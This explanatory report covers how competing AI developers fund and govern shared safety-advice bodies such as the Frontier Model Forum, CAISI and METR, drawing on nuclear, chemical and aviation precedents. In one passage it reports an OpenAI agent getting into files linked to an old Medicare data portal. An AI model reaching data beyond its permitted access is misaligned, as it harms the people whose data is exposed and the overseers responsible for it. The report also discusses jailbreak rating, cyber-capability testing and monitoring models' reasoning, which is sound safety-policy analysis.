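# Shared technical safety-advice bodies for competing developers: funding, neutrality and authority

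## What a shared safety-advice body does and why competitors would pay for one

A shared technical safety-advice body is an organisation that gives the same technical safety guidance to several independent organisations, many of them commercial rivals. These organisations are its members and usually pay towards its costs. American nuclear operators set up one such body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979. The nearest equivalent among AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites it as a prominent case of rivals cooperating through an intermediary. Its members include frontier developers (companies that build AI models at or near the current limit of capability) such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

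Guidance means technical advice that a member may decline without breaking a rule. Research costs and reputation both give competing companies reasons to pay for a body that offers it, even though such advice can seem weak and they have good reasons to keep their safety work to themselves.

### Advising, setting standards, evaluating and regulating

People often confuse advice with three related jobs, partly because one organisation may do several of them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) distinguishes safety research and consensus-building from setting standards, helping developers to implement them and monitoring compliance. For competing developers, a slightly coarser division is enough, and one example can illustrate it. A developer has trained a new model and wants to know, before release, whether it could break into a company's computer network without human help.

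An adviser would give the developer a method for testing its model. The guidance might explain which practice networks to build, how many attempts to allow, which software tools to give the model, and how to tell whether a model failed because it cannot do the task or because the testers did not get the best out of it. The developer would use what it finds helpful and ignore the rest.

A standard turns part of that method into a written requirement, such as a set number of attempts on a set number of networks, made by staff who did not train the model, with logs kept for an agreed period. It need not have the force of law, but two auditors who look at the same logs should agree on whether the developer conformed. "Consider giving the model more time" is good advice, but it would not work as a standard because auditors could not tell from the logs whether a developer had followed it.

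Evaluators test one particular model and report the result. When they work for an organisation other than the developer, their work is called third-party evaluation. The institutes that the British and American governments set up to test AI models do this, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes their agreement to build a common approach to testing and carry out at least one joint exercise. The developer learns how its model did, but the result may not help other developers work out how to test theirs.

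Regulating means requiring the developer to have the model tested and punishing it if it refuses. The Australian government proposed this in November 2026. Under the proposal, as described in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier companies operating in the country would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties", and the existing Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The government has not published a draft law or a threshold for which models the rules would cover.

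A body's name is a poor guide to which of these jobs it does. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes a plan modelled on the American regulator of brokers and investment firms. That regulator is a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs or pays for and which sets and enforces rules for its members, so "standards body" covers only part of the idea. The distinction matters because a developer will describe a botched test more readily to an adviser than to a body that can fine the developer, and an adviser who never hears about botched tests has less to teach.

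### The cost of finding out

Working out how to test for a dangerous capability is research, and nearly all the money for research is spent before there is any result. Once the result exists, others can copy it cheaply. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that both features are strong in AI safety research, because its products are mostly ideas and methods, and that competing companies will therefore do too little exploratory research. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and wants governments to make some insurance compulsory, so he has an interest in finding a market failure. But this step of his argument is the standard economic case for public research grants and does not depend on insurance.

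He also says where the argument does not apply. A developer that stops its chatbot from inventing facts wins customers, so competition already encourages that work. Customers do not reward a company for preventing a catastrophe that was unlikely to happen anyway, so the shortage should be worst for rare and severe risks, such as the network break-in in the example.

Suppose, for illustration, that a good study of how to run the break-in test costs $10m and that its findings are worth $4m to each of five developers. A developer that paid for the study alone would lose $6m, so none does, even though the study would be worth $20m to the five together. If all five split the bill equally, each pays $2m and has a net gain of $2m.

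| Developers paying | Cost to each payer | Net result for each payer | Net result for each developer that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.0m | +$2.0m | nobody is out |
| 4 | $2.5m | +$1.5m | +$4.0m |
| 3 | $3.3m | +$0.7m | +$4.0m |
| 2 | $5.0m | –$1.0m | no study, so nothing |
| 1 | $10.0m | –$6.0m | no study, so nothing |

The last column shows the problem. If the findings reach everyone, a developer that leaves the group of five still gets $4m of value without paying its $2m share. This is free riding, benefiting from guidance that others paid for. A second developer can also leave, and the remaining three will still find the study worth buying. A third would not leave, because the remaining two would not buy the study and the leaver would lose its $0.7m gain. A developer that has left would not rejoin the three either, because its gain would fall from $4m to $1.5m.

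McEvoy's *Not It* models the general case, in which every contributor pays a cost c and each contribution is worth b to everybody in a group of n, where b is smaller than c but n times b is larger. Contributing is worthwhile only if at least c/b members (rounded up) do it, and that smallest workable group is also the only stable one. In this model each extra contributor adds to the benefit, whereas an extra payer for the study only lowers the bill for the rest, but the reasoning about who leaves and when is the same.

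The group's total gain is $10m whether three developers pay or all five do, so free riding by two of them changes who pays but costs the group nothing overall. The danger is that fewer than three will agree to pay. Each developer would rather be one of the two outsiders, and it can try to become one by refusing early and leaving the others to choose between paying and going without.

McEvoy tested this on students in groups of ten, who could see one another's decisions as they made them. When a group needed three contributors, it found them in 96% of trials. When it needed six, the figure fell to 62%, and most of the first moves were refusals. The five developers need three payers, the same proportion as in the harder version, but the comparison is only suggestive. McEvoy reshuffled his groups every round and charged nobody when too few joined. AI developers deal with the same few rivals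 year after year, which may help them cooperate, though competing for customers surely does not help.

Developers may be able to negotiate a voluntary cost-sharing agreement, but such agreements are fragile. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain and enforce agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, point out that in a truly voluntary arrangement each party first decides whether to join the bargaining at all. Outcomes in their model range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even very small negotiating costs upset the efficient outcome. They conclude that some coercion restores it. Hong and Lim (2016) tested the same two stages in an experiment. Participants fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson predicted, particularly in larger groups.

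### One company's accident, everyone's problem

Nuclear operators built INPO after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and saving money does not explain that timing. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the main hardware failure, in a relief valve, had happened eleven times before, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. Nobody had shared that experience across the industry, and operators regarded learning from one another as peripheral.

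The accident at one company's plant hurt the whole industry. INPO's founding chairman later said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, quote him in support of a wider theory that companies in one industry share a reputation much as fishermen share a fishery. Outsiders cannot easily see how careful each company is, so they judge all of them by the one in the news. Governments may also penalise a whole industry because they cannot identify the culprits, or because a single rule is easier to administer. The United States charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps when it could not establish who had filled them.

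Something similar may have begun in AI. The Australian proposal came out of an investigation into a single developer's incident, in which an OpenAI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) got into files linked to an old Medicare data portal. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* quotes ministers as saying that the new obligations would apply to "all frontier AI companies" that want to operate in the country. If they become law, OpenAI's rivals will have to meet them too. In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, compares AI with nuclear power. He grants that algorithms are harder to count than nuclear material and that industry-led governance can turn into a cartel or a publicity exercise.

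Withholding the study's findings from developers who haven't paid would discourage free riding, but it could also hurt the developers who have. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, which draws on the European chlorine industry, argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning that its level depends on the worst performer. If that holds for AI, an accident at a careless developer would also damage the reputations of careful ones, so they would do better to give that developer the break-in test for free than to have it go without.

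Trout adds a reason that would apply even to companies with no selfish motives, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, the most mistaken of them decides for everyone. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of five developers has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe to release, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 – 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Better test methods and shared findings would lower that chance. But they would also make the errors less independent, and a shared body has to take seriously the risk that a flaw in the common method could mislead all five at once.

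The reputation argument shows why companies would gain from policing one another, but not that they will do so. As Barnett and King recount, Mancur Olson and Garrett Hardin, the standard authorities of the 1960s, expected that voluntary bodies of this kind would never arise, because each participant does better by breaking the agreement. Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that had managed fisheries and forests themselves when the users could negotiate, observe and enforce common rules.

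The nuclear record is consistent with both views. Trout notes that a 1975 American law already obliged every operator to help cover the others' losses from a major accident, yet the operators created no effective body of their own until after Three Mile Island, four years later. Lenox (2004) reports in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that chemical companies, too, launched their joint safety programme, Responsible Care, in 1989 in response to an already bad public image.

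### Reasons to stay away

A developer might agree with all of this and still decline to join, partly to protect its secrets. To get useful advice on the break-in test, it has to describe what its model can do, how its staff get the best performance from it and perhaps when it plans to release the model. This is competitively sensitive information, which rivals could use to copy the developer or coordinate with it. Coordination raises competition-law issues, and Felstead observes that the prospect of an antitrust case may deter developers from cooperating on safety even if their fears have no good legal basis.

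The other reason is that good advice helps rivals, especially those furthest behind. Suppose one of the five developers is well ahead in testing, and to take part it must share methods whose secrecy is worth $3m to it. The study is worth $4m to this developer, but after paying its $2m share of the bill and losing the $3m of secrecy, it would be $1m worse off. It will therefore stay out, and the body will lose the member with the most to teach. This problem differs from free riding because the developer will stay out even if that means nobody gets the study, so reminding it that the group needs one more payer won't help.

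Felstead replies that developers can cooperate on safety while still competing over everything else. That works better for some kinds of knowledge than for others. A developer can report that a test gave false reassurance while giving away very little, but explaining how to get a model to do its best on a hard task also helps competitors build a better product.

### Who pays, who decides and why anyone should follow

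Such a body first needs money, which can come from members' dues or a levy. Members agree on the dues among themselves and can stop paying at any time, as in the worked example. A law or regulator obliges companies to pay a levy, which stops them from benefiting without contributing. However, a levy needs a government willing to impose it and gives that government influence over the body.

Funding raises the question of who decides what the advice says. A developer whose model would do badly in a demanding break-in test would prefer an easier one, and that developer may be one of the body's largest funders. A body is captured when its judgement shifts towards the interests of those who fund or staff it. The usual protection is a firewall, a rule that keeps funders from choosing, conducting or publishing the technical work. But a firewall that is too strict deprives the body of expertise,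 because the people who know most about frontier models work for the funders.

Developers also need a reason to follow advice they are free to decline. A developer that learns a few weeks before a release that its tests were too short can delay or carry on, and carrying on is cheaper unless it brings a sanction, such as a bad rating, a higher insurance premium, a fine or expulsion. Drawing on the history of New York's banks, Yue and Ingram argue in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem* that an industry can protect its common reputation if it has effective sanctions and can exclude offenders. Exclusion is harder to use when an offender's accident would still hurt everyone, because an expelled developer keeps building models but no longer gets the advice.

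## Where AI developers get common safety guidance now

As of December 2026, rival AI developers can get common safety guidance from at least five organisations. The Frontier Model Forum belongs to the developers. The American and British governments each run an institute that tests frontier models, and two non-profits, METR and MLCommons, publish comparisons that any developer can use.

### Six members and a small budget

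Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House of Representatives subcommittee by the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), listed the same six members in June 2026. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

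To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a developer can be some way behind the leaders and still qualify. A company also needs a safety record. According to the Forum's *Membership* page in 2024, applicants had to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for handling them, support outside research, and have a review process that could delay or suspend a release. They also had to promise at least three years of financial support, which makes it harder to withdraw when payment is due.

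These conditions exclude careless developers, but the Forum publishes its reports free online. In return for their fees, members get a say in the advice and access to a private channel for sharing warnings about threats and vulnerabilities.

The Frontier Model Forum's board has six people, one from each company. Four of them work in policy or public affairs, according to the job titles in the Forum's *Annual Report* for 2024–25. OpenAI's representative, for example, is its head of national security policy, and Google DeepMind's runs frontier policy and public affairs. The specialists are in working groups that write or inform the guidance.

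The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation under American tax law, the usual category for trade associations. These associations may lobby, but the Forum's policy is not to. It answers government consultations and had published five responses by July 2026. Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures, but he then urged policymakers to strengthen existing voluntary channels for sharing information "rather than creating entirely new channels". Although he was not lobbying for a bill, he was taking a position on policy that suits companies that would rather not answer to a new institution.

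The Forum's operating revenue was $2m in the 2024 financial year and $3m in 2025. If the six members split the $3m equally, each would pay $500,000. The full $3m would cover less than a third of the $10m break-in study imagined earlier, and the Forum has other costs. Administration made up between 35% and 42% of its spending in those two years.

The AI Safety Fund has also paid for research. The four founding companies and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, set up the $12m fund in late 2023. It gave $4m to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2m to 11 recipients in November 2025. One grant helped the non-profit SecureBio build a test of whether a model can give practical help with laboratory work on viruses. The test has 322 questions, many of which depend on photographs or microscope images, and developers' safety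 teams can run it on their own models.

An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, so the companies that supplied part of the money now oversee the body that distributes it.

### Briefs, reports and a way to rate jailbreaks

By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. A brief usually deals with one practical question. In March 2025, for instance, the Forum proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: public, shared only with trusted experts, and kept private by the developer. It is similarly cautious with its own work. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page, experts review all its material on cyber threats before publication.

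The Frontier Model Forum's technical reports are about frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will recognise a dangerous model and what they will do about it. Twelve developers had published one by April 2025, when the series began. The first report covered tests of dangerous capabilities, and the Forum noted in it that it left out how to check that safeguards work. *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), published two months later, describes the safeguards that members use or are researching and their shortcomings. In August the Forum added a report on outside assessments, but recommended them only "where appropriate", so a developer that doesn't want one can decide that it isn't appropriate.

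None of the five reports is mainly about alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match what its developers intend. The closest is a January 2026 brief on whether people can catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning.

The newest product, from November 2026, is a method for rating jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Companies currently judge the same jailbreak differently and may fix a minor one before a serious one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* gives each jailbreak four scores, for how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that produces working attack code from a single pasted sentence should therefore rank far above one that takes an expert a week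 and produces textbook material. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the method to CVSS, the common system for rating software flaws.

Anthropic had earlier published a draft severity scale, which suggests how one member's work can become a shared method. Five of the six members gave statements supporting the Forum's version. Meta did not, but that alone doesn't show that it objects.

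The rating method is closer to a standard than anything else the Forum has published, but the Forum is still checking whether different assessors give similar ratings. It is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and plans a revised version.

### Applying the advice to the break-in test

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) deals with the kind of risk facing the developer in the earlier example, which wants to know whether its new model could break into a company's network without human help.

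The developer should begin with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the system and how. The Forum suggests starting from the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, then listing the steps an attacker would have to take and identifying those where attackers tend to get stuck. A model that helps with these harder steps is more worrying than one that speeds up the easy ones.

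Next, the developer needs a threshold at which it will investigate further or add safeguards. Members' frameworks mostly use versions of two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out a whole attack by itself. The break-in test is mainly relevant to the second.

Developers often test at three points: before adding safeguards, to find the most the model can do; after adding them; and shortly before release, in case further training has changed the result. The Forum describes several ways of testing, along with their weaknesses:

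- In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to solve a set security puzzle, such as getting into a deliberately vulnerable machine. It may have seen the solution during training, and developers give their models different tools, which makes their results hard to compare.
- A cyber range is a simulated network. It is more realistic, but usually has no defenders trying to stop the attack.
- A controlled trial compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. This measures help to a human attacker, so it suits the first threshold better than the break-in question.

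The Forum advises against relying on any single result. It lists five tasks as especially good warning signs if a model does them much better than existing tools: planning an attack, finding a previously unknown software flaw, writing complex malware, gaining further access inside a system, and attacking a well-defended target from start to finish. If the evidence suggests the model is dangerous, the Forum advises the developer to add several layers of safeguards and test them on the system as customers will use it.

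All this would save a newcomer a good deal of work, but it would not settle the hardest decision, which is how much capability is too much. The members' own thresholds, as of January 2026, differ considerably. Amazon's threshold covers help to a moderately skilled attacker, someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. One of Microsoft's covers attackers of low to medium skill. To cross Meta's first threshold, a model must compromise a fully patched corporate network automatically, without a human attacker. A model that helped a moderately skilled hacker find and exploit new flaws, but could not break into such a network alone, would cross Amazon's threshold but might not cross Meta's.

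The Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" leave developers to use their own judgement and make companies hard to compare. It also leaves open how much evidence is needed to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, how test scores translate into real risk, and which combination of safeguards is best. The "emerging consensus" it describes is about which dangers to look for, and members have not agreed on how dangerous a model must be before they act.

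Developers also choose different tests. The Forum gives a partial list of nine public cyber benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) that its members have cited. None was cited by more than three of the six members, and seven were cited by only one. Tests also go out of date quickly. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta had all cited Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Less than two months after the report came out, as Meserole told Congress, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had completed every Cybench task. A developer comparing advanced models would already need a harder test.

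### A body run by the companies it advises

When the Forum launched, Harrison Dupré mocked it in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI* as another attempt by an industry to regulate itself. Calling it self-regulation is misleading, since the Forum sets no binding rules and issues no fines. A more serious problem is that the Forum is not independent.

In an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, one contributor said that some industry groups are cheap publicity while others are powerful and independent, and asked where the Forum stood, how large its budget was and whom its staff answered to. According to the Forum's own documents, it had $3m in 2025, and its executive director works under a board of members' representatives. The Forum is clearly not independent, but its 18 briefs and working grant programme make it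 more than a publicity exercise.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper, makes a broader complaint without naming the Forum. It argues that a few powerful developers write their own safety standards with almost no oversight, and proposes a hazard scale set by the government, with independent examiners inside the companies. The cyber report gives this complaint some support, because it collects the thresholds that members chose for themselves but does not rank them or call any of them too lax.

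Meserole's testimony is the closest thing to a reply, although he was not answering these critics. He said he had joined the Forum because the public and policymakers would need trusted ways to learn what frontier models can do, and he argued that building on existing relationships is faster than starting new institutions. The Forum can also point out that it publishes most of its guidance, consults outside biosafety experts and has invited anyone to criticise the jailbreak ratings.

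This is a good argument for having such a body, but it does not answer the objection about who controls it. The cyber report presents what member companies agreed on in their discussions. A recommendation that one of them strongly disliked would be hard to include, even if everyone acted in good faith.

### The American and British institutes

Governments could supply advice that developers do not control. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department. It advises developers partly through written guidance and asks for comments on it. The Frontier Model Forum responded to draft guidance on the misuse of AI models in September 2024 and to a CAISI request about the security of AI agents in March 2026. Some of the government's advice to developers may therefore have come from developers themselves.

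CAISI also works with companies individually. According to Meserole, many developers have voluntary arrangements to share information with it. It has tested models before release. In 2024, CAISI and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model using methods that included capture-the-flag exercises and a simulated network. A joint test gives the developer a second opinion on its own results from people who don't sell a product.

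The British institute also publishes some of its findings, so companies can use them even if it did not test their models. In April 2026 it reported on the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a version of which had completed an attack on a complex simulated network that the institute had built. Rivals could learn from the report that a frontier model was now capable of such an attack, and that they should test their own models on something at least as hard.

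CAISI's place in American policy has been unsettled. In June 2026, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them. The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have given CAISI a formal legal basis and $100m a year. By comparison, participants in *ModelTalk*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion in September, referred to "CAISI's $10 million".

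The draft would also have required frontier developers to hire private auditors licensed by CAISI. The auditors would have judged whether a company's precautions were adequate, as well as whether it followed its own framework. In July the same two sponsors introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act. thezvi, who says he had not studied the bill in detail, reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that it would give enforcement to a new under secretary of commerce and leave CAISI out. He counts this against the bill, but developers may be franker with CAISI if it cannot punish them.

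### Comparisons from outside

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, also compares the safety policies that developers publish. The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report links to METR's December 2025 comparison. A company writing or revising its safety policy can use the comparison to see what its rivals have promised and what its own policy leaves out. The company doesn't need to join anything or disclose information about its models, and METR can publish without the companies' agreement.

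METR needs developers to give it access for deeper work. The ChinaTalk participants discussed which outsiders should have access to companies' internal conversations, and the programme's summary refers to METR's "monopoly on trust". That trust gives METR influence with developers, but many companies could also end up sharing its blind spots.

Outside comparison can also show whether companies follow similar practices. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked the reports released with OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each report included useful details that the other two lacked. All three companies belong to the Forum, which had published its tiers for sharing biological test results that March. Membership had not yet produced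 uniform reports, but the tiers were preliminary and only weeks or months old, so the differences are weak evidence that members ignored them.

MLCommons, a consortium that builds shared benchmarks, gives developers guidance in the form of scores. Its AILuminate benchmark rates how safely models respond in ordinary use and under jailbreak attempts. MLCommons tested 39 models, and none did as well under attack as its ordinary safety rating would suggest. A developer can use these results to see how much its safeguards weaken under attack, but it would need something like the Forum's rating method to decide which successful attack to fix first.

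### Who pays and who has power

None of these bodies can order a developer to change a model or delay its release. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set and enforce rules, is not in the table because it is not yet operating.

| Body | Who pays | Governing board | Form of advice | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its six members | One representative from each member | Briefs, technical reports, working groups, jailbreak ratings | Decides whom to admit; members may decline its advice |
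| CAISI | US taxpayers | None of its own; answers to the Commerce Department | Written guidance and voluntary tests | None; developers cooperate by choice |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | None of its own; answers to the science and technology department | Tests of models and published findings | None; developers cooperate by choice |
| METR | Mainly charitable donors | Its own directors | Policy comparisons and evaluations | Only the effect of its findings on a company's reputation |
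| MLCommons | Mainly its member organisations | Its own directors | Public benchmarks and scores | Only the effect of a poor score |

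## How shared guidance is produced

Shared advisory bodies tend to work in the same order. They choose a problem, pool evidence and staff, run tests if they need to, write a draft, get comments from outsiders, publish and later revise. The Frontier Model Forum has done this only since 2023, but three American bodies have done it for longer.

The Design Institute for Emergency Relief Systems (DIERS) began in 1976 as a consortium of 29 chemical companies that wanted to know how large a reactor's emergency vent should be. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), a professional society, backed the consortium and in 1985 founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), which publishes guidance books for chemical plants. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies jointly choose safety measures through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), founded in 1997.

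| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What commonly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Accident records and members' worries | A question narrow enough to answer | The body picks an easy topic or avoids one that a member dislikes |
| Pooling evidence and staff | Money, records and engineers on loan | A team with common evidence | Members hold back data, or small ones have nobody to send |
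| Joint tests | An agreed experiment | Results that members can all use | Test conditions are too far from real ones |
| Drafting | Findings and members' own practices | Recommendations | The wording is weak enough for everyone to accept |
| Outside review | A draft | Corrections | Reviewers come from the same circle as the writers |
| Publication | The agreed text | Guidance that non-members can use too | Nobody has the job of carrying it out |
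| Revision | New accidents and experience | An updated text | Volunteers are busy and the old text stays in use |

### Choosing the problem

DIERS addressed the narrow question of how wide to make the vent that keeps a chemical reactor from bursting. Many chemical reactions give off heat and speed up as they get hotter. If the reactor's cooling fails, such a reaction keeps accelerating, which engineers call a runaway reaction, and the rising pressure can burst the vessel. The vent opens at a set pressure, and engineers have to decide its width in advance.

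Predicting what will come out of a reactor's relief vent is difficult. When the vent opens, the pressure drops and the hot liquid boils throughout, rather like a shaken fizzy drink when it is opened. If the bubbles cannot escape the liquid fast enough, the mixture swells up to the vent and leaves as froth. Doup points out in *Review and Update on Design Institute for Emergency Relief Systems (DIERS)* that a reactor can lose most of its liquid this way, and that the designer doesn't know how fast the reaction will be going when the vent opens.

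Froth is heavier than vapour and flows more slowly, so it needs a wider opening. Suppose a runaway reaction produces 4 cubic metres of vapour a second. If vapour alone leaves at 200 metres a second, the vent needs an area of 4/200 = 0.02 square metres, or a pipe about 16cm across. If froth leaves at 40 metres a second, the area is 4/40 = 0.1 square metres, and the pipe must be about 36cm across. A designer who wrongly assumed that only vapour would come out would fit a vent with a fifth of the necessary area. Real calculations are harder because the reaction keeps heating the contents while the vessel empties.

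CCPS had a much wider subject. In December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and caused a release of toxic gas. AIChE's *CCPS Celebrates 40 Years at Global Congress on Process Safety* (2025) reports more than 3,000 deaths and over 100,000 injuries. Two months after the release, industry leaders asked AIChE to lead a joint effort to prevent such disasters. The subject was too broad for any single experiment, so CCPS has covered it book by book.

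CAST also began after a series of disasters. Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. A White House commission then called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. CAST decided to start with three types of accident: loss of control in flight, crashes during approach and landing, and "controlled flight into terrain", in which the pilots of a working plane fly it into the ground without realising. These three types accounted for 58 of the 85 fatal accidents in American commercial aviation between 1988 and 1997, according to *Aviation Safety* (2000), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

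CAST began with the best-understood problem on that list, crashes into terrain. The team could build on work by the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that had already studied more than 250 such crashes and near-crashes. CAST did not start on loss of control, the largest cause of fatal accidents among American operators, until September 1999, 17 months after the government announced the wider programme. Government participants told GAO that starting with an easier problem had helped members develop their method and get used to it. That order seems reasonable for a new body of wary participants, but it delayed work on the deadliest problem.

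A separate committee on cabin safety ruled out any measure that needed a new regulation, because some participants thought rule-making was too slow and unlikely to produce agreement. This excluded those measures without anyone having to veto them openly. The committee was left with educating passengers, so it produced brochures, announcements and a checklist.

### Money, people and evidence

DIERS spent $1.6m, according to AIChE's *About DIERS*. If the 29 companies had split that equally, each would have paid about $55,000 for the whole project, which is very little next to the cost of a burst reactor. One contractor, Fauske & Associates, did about 95% of the work, so the companies did not need to trust a rival's laboratory. (Doup, whose account this is, works for Fauske.)

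CAST needed experts' time more than a laboratory. Its team on approach and landing included airline pilots, a Boeing engineer, a consultant for Airbus and specialists from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the government regulator. Each member organisation sends the executive committee someone senior enough to commit the organisation to action. Members keep sensitive data confidential unless its owner agrees to share it.

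The first analysis team studied crashes into terrain using ten well-documented accident reports from several countries. It wrote out the sequence of events in each accident, including problems that the official investigators had not spelled out, and asked what might have interrupted that sequence. The team identified 106 possible measures. This method suits accidents that investigators have already examined closely. It is less helpful for dangers that have not yet caused an accident, and developers testing whether a model could break into a company's network would have far fewer cases to study.

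Smaller members find it harder to take part. An official told GAO that some groups representing private and business flying had too few people to serve on several teams at once, which was one reason for delays in that part of the programme. A body that relies on loaned staff will also tend to hear more from the members that can spare them.

### What the DIERS tests produced

The DIERS researchers ran 45 tests in vessels of about 32 litres and 25 in vessels of about 2,000 litres, according to ioMosaic, a company that distributes the results. In some tests they released the pressure on liquids such as water, soapy water and ethylbenzene. In others they let styrene, a raw material for plastics, go into a runaway reaction. They recorded the temperature, the pressure and the share of the vessel filled with gas throughout each test.

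Using two sizes mattered because a formula that works in a bucket may fail in a reactor. With both sets of results, the researchers could check their predictions at a scale closer to a chemical plant's. They also published details of the apparatus so others could analyse the data independently.

The method that came out of this begins with a small sample. An engineer puts it in a bench-top apparatus that imitates a runaway and measures how the temperature and pressure climb. The next step is to work out where the pressure comes from, because there are three possibilities:

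- In a vapour system, the pressure comes from boiling. Boiling also carries heat away, so opening the vent helps to hold the temperature down.
- In a gassy system, the reaction itself makes gas that builds up in the vessel. Letting it out relieves the pressure but does not cool the contents in the same way.
- A hybrid system has both.

The engineer then predicts whether froth will reach the vent and calculates the vent size, using either a computer program that DIERS developed or simplified equations. The simplified equations let ordinary plant engineers use the research even if they had never read the test reports.

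A later update, *Runaway reaction characterization and vent sizing based on DIERS methodology*, added results for about fifty chemical systems used in industry. The systems varied widely in their runaway behavior and in the vent sizes they needed, so copying another plant's vent size would be a poor substitute for testing. Companies can skip the work a method requires even when the method is available. Singh and Huh, in *Pressure Relief Sizing of Reactive System using DIERS Simplified Methods*, write that runaway reactions still kill people, often because designers knew too little about the reaction and chose an inadequate relief system. Singh and Huh work for a consultancy in this field, but they criticize the lack of knowledge about the chemicals more than they criticize the equations.

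### Writing recommendations that members will accept

CCPS doesn't usually need new experiments, because much of what it publishes describes what experienced companies already do. A committee of engineers from member companies typically agrees on a book's scope and supplies examples from their plants. The engineers or a hired writer then draft the book, the committee argues over the draft, and reviewers who did not work on it send comments. CCPS published its first book, *Guidelines for Hazard Evaluation Procedures*, in 1985, the year it was founded. The book came out much faster than the DIERS research, which took eight years, because it compiled existing methods for finding hazards.

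A committee risks writing down only what all its members already do. Any member can resist a sentence that would make its own plant look bad, and the simplest way to settle the objection is to replace "do this" with "consider doing this". The resulting advice is true, but a careless company can agree with it without changing what it does.

Documents from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) contain both strong and weak wording. Its *Approach and Landing Accident Reduction (ALAR) Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT)* (2001) lists 192 ideas. One is to fit aural warnings that tell pilots when they have reached their minimum altitude, which an inspector could check by looking in the cockpit. Another is that airlines should ensure their training programmes "emphasize the importance of adequate preflight planning". No airline would object to that, and it would be hard to show that one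 had ignored it. But the list also includes ideas that members may well have disliked, such as not rewarding pilots for completing a route.

CAST had many ideas to choose from, such as fitting existing planes with equipment that automatically calls out the altitude on final approach. The first team rated each idea, on a scale up to 6, by how well it would have prevented the accidents the team had studied. A second team rated how feasible each idea was, from 1 to 3, by averaging scores for six things: whether it was technically possible, whether anyone could pay for it, whether it would work in daily operations, how long it would take, whether it needed a lengthy regulatory process, and whether the public would accept it.

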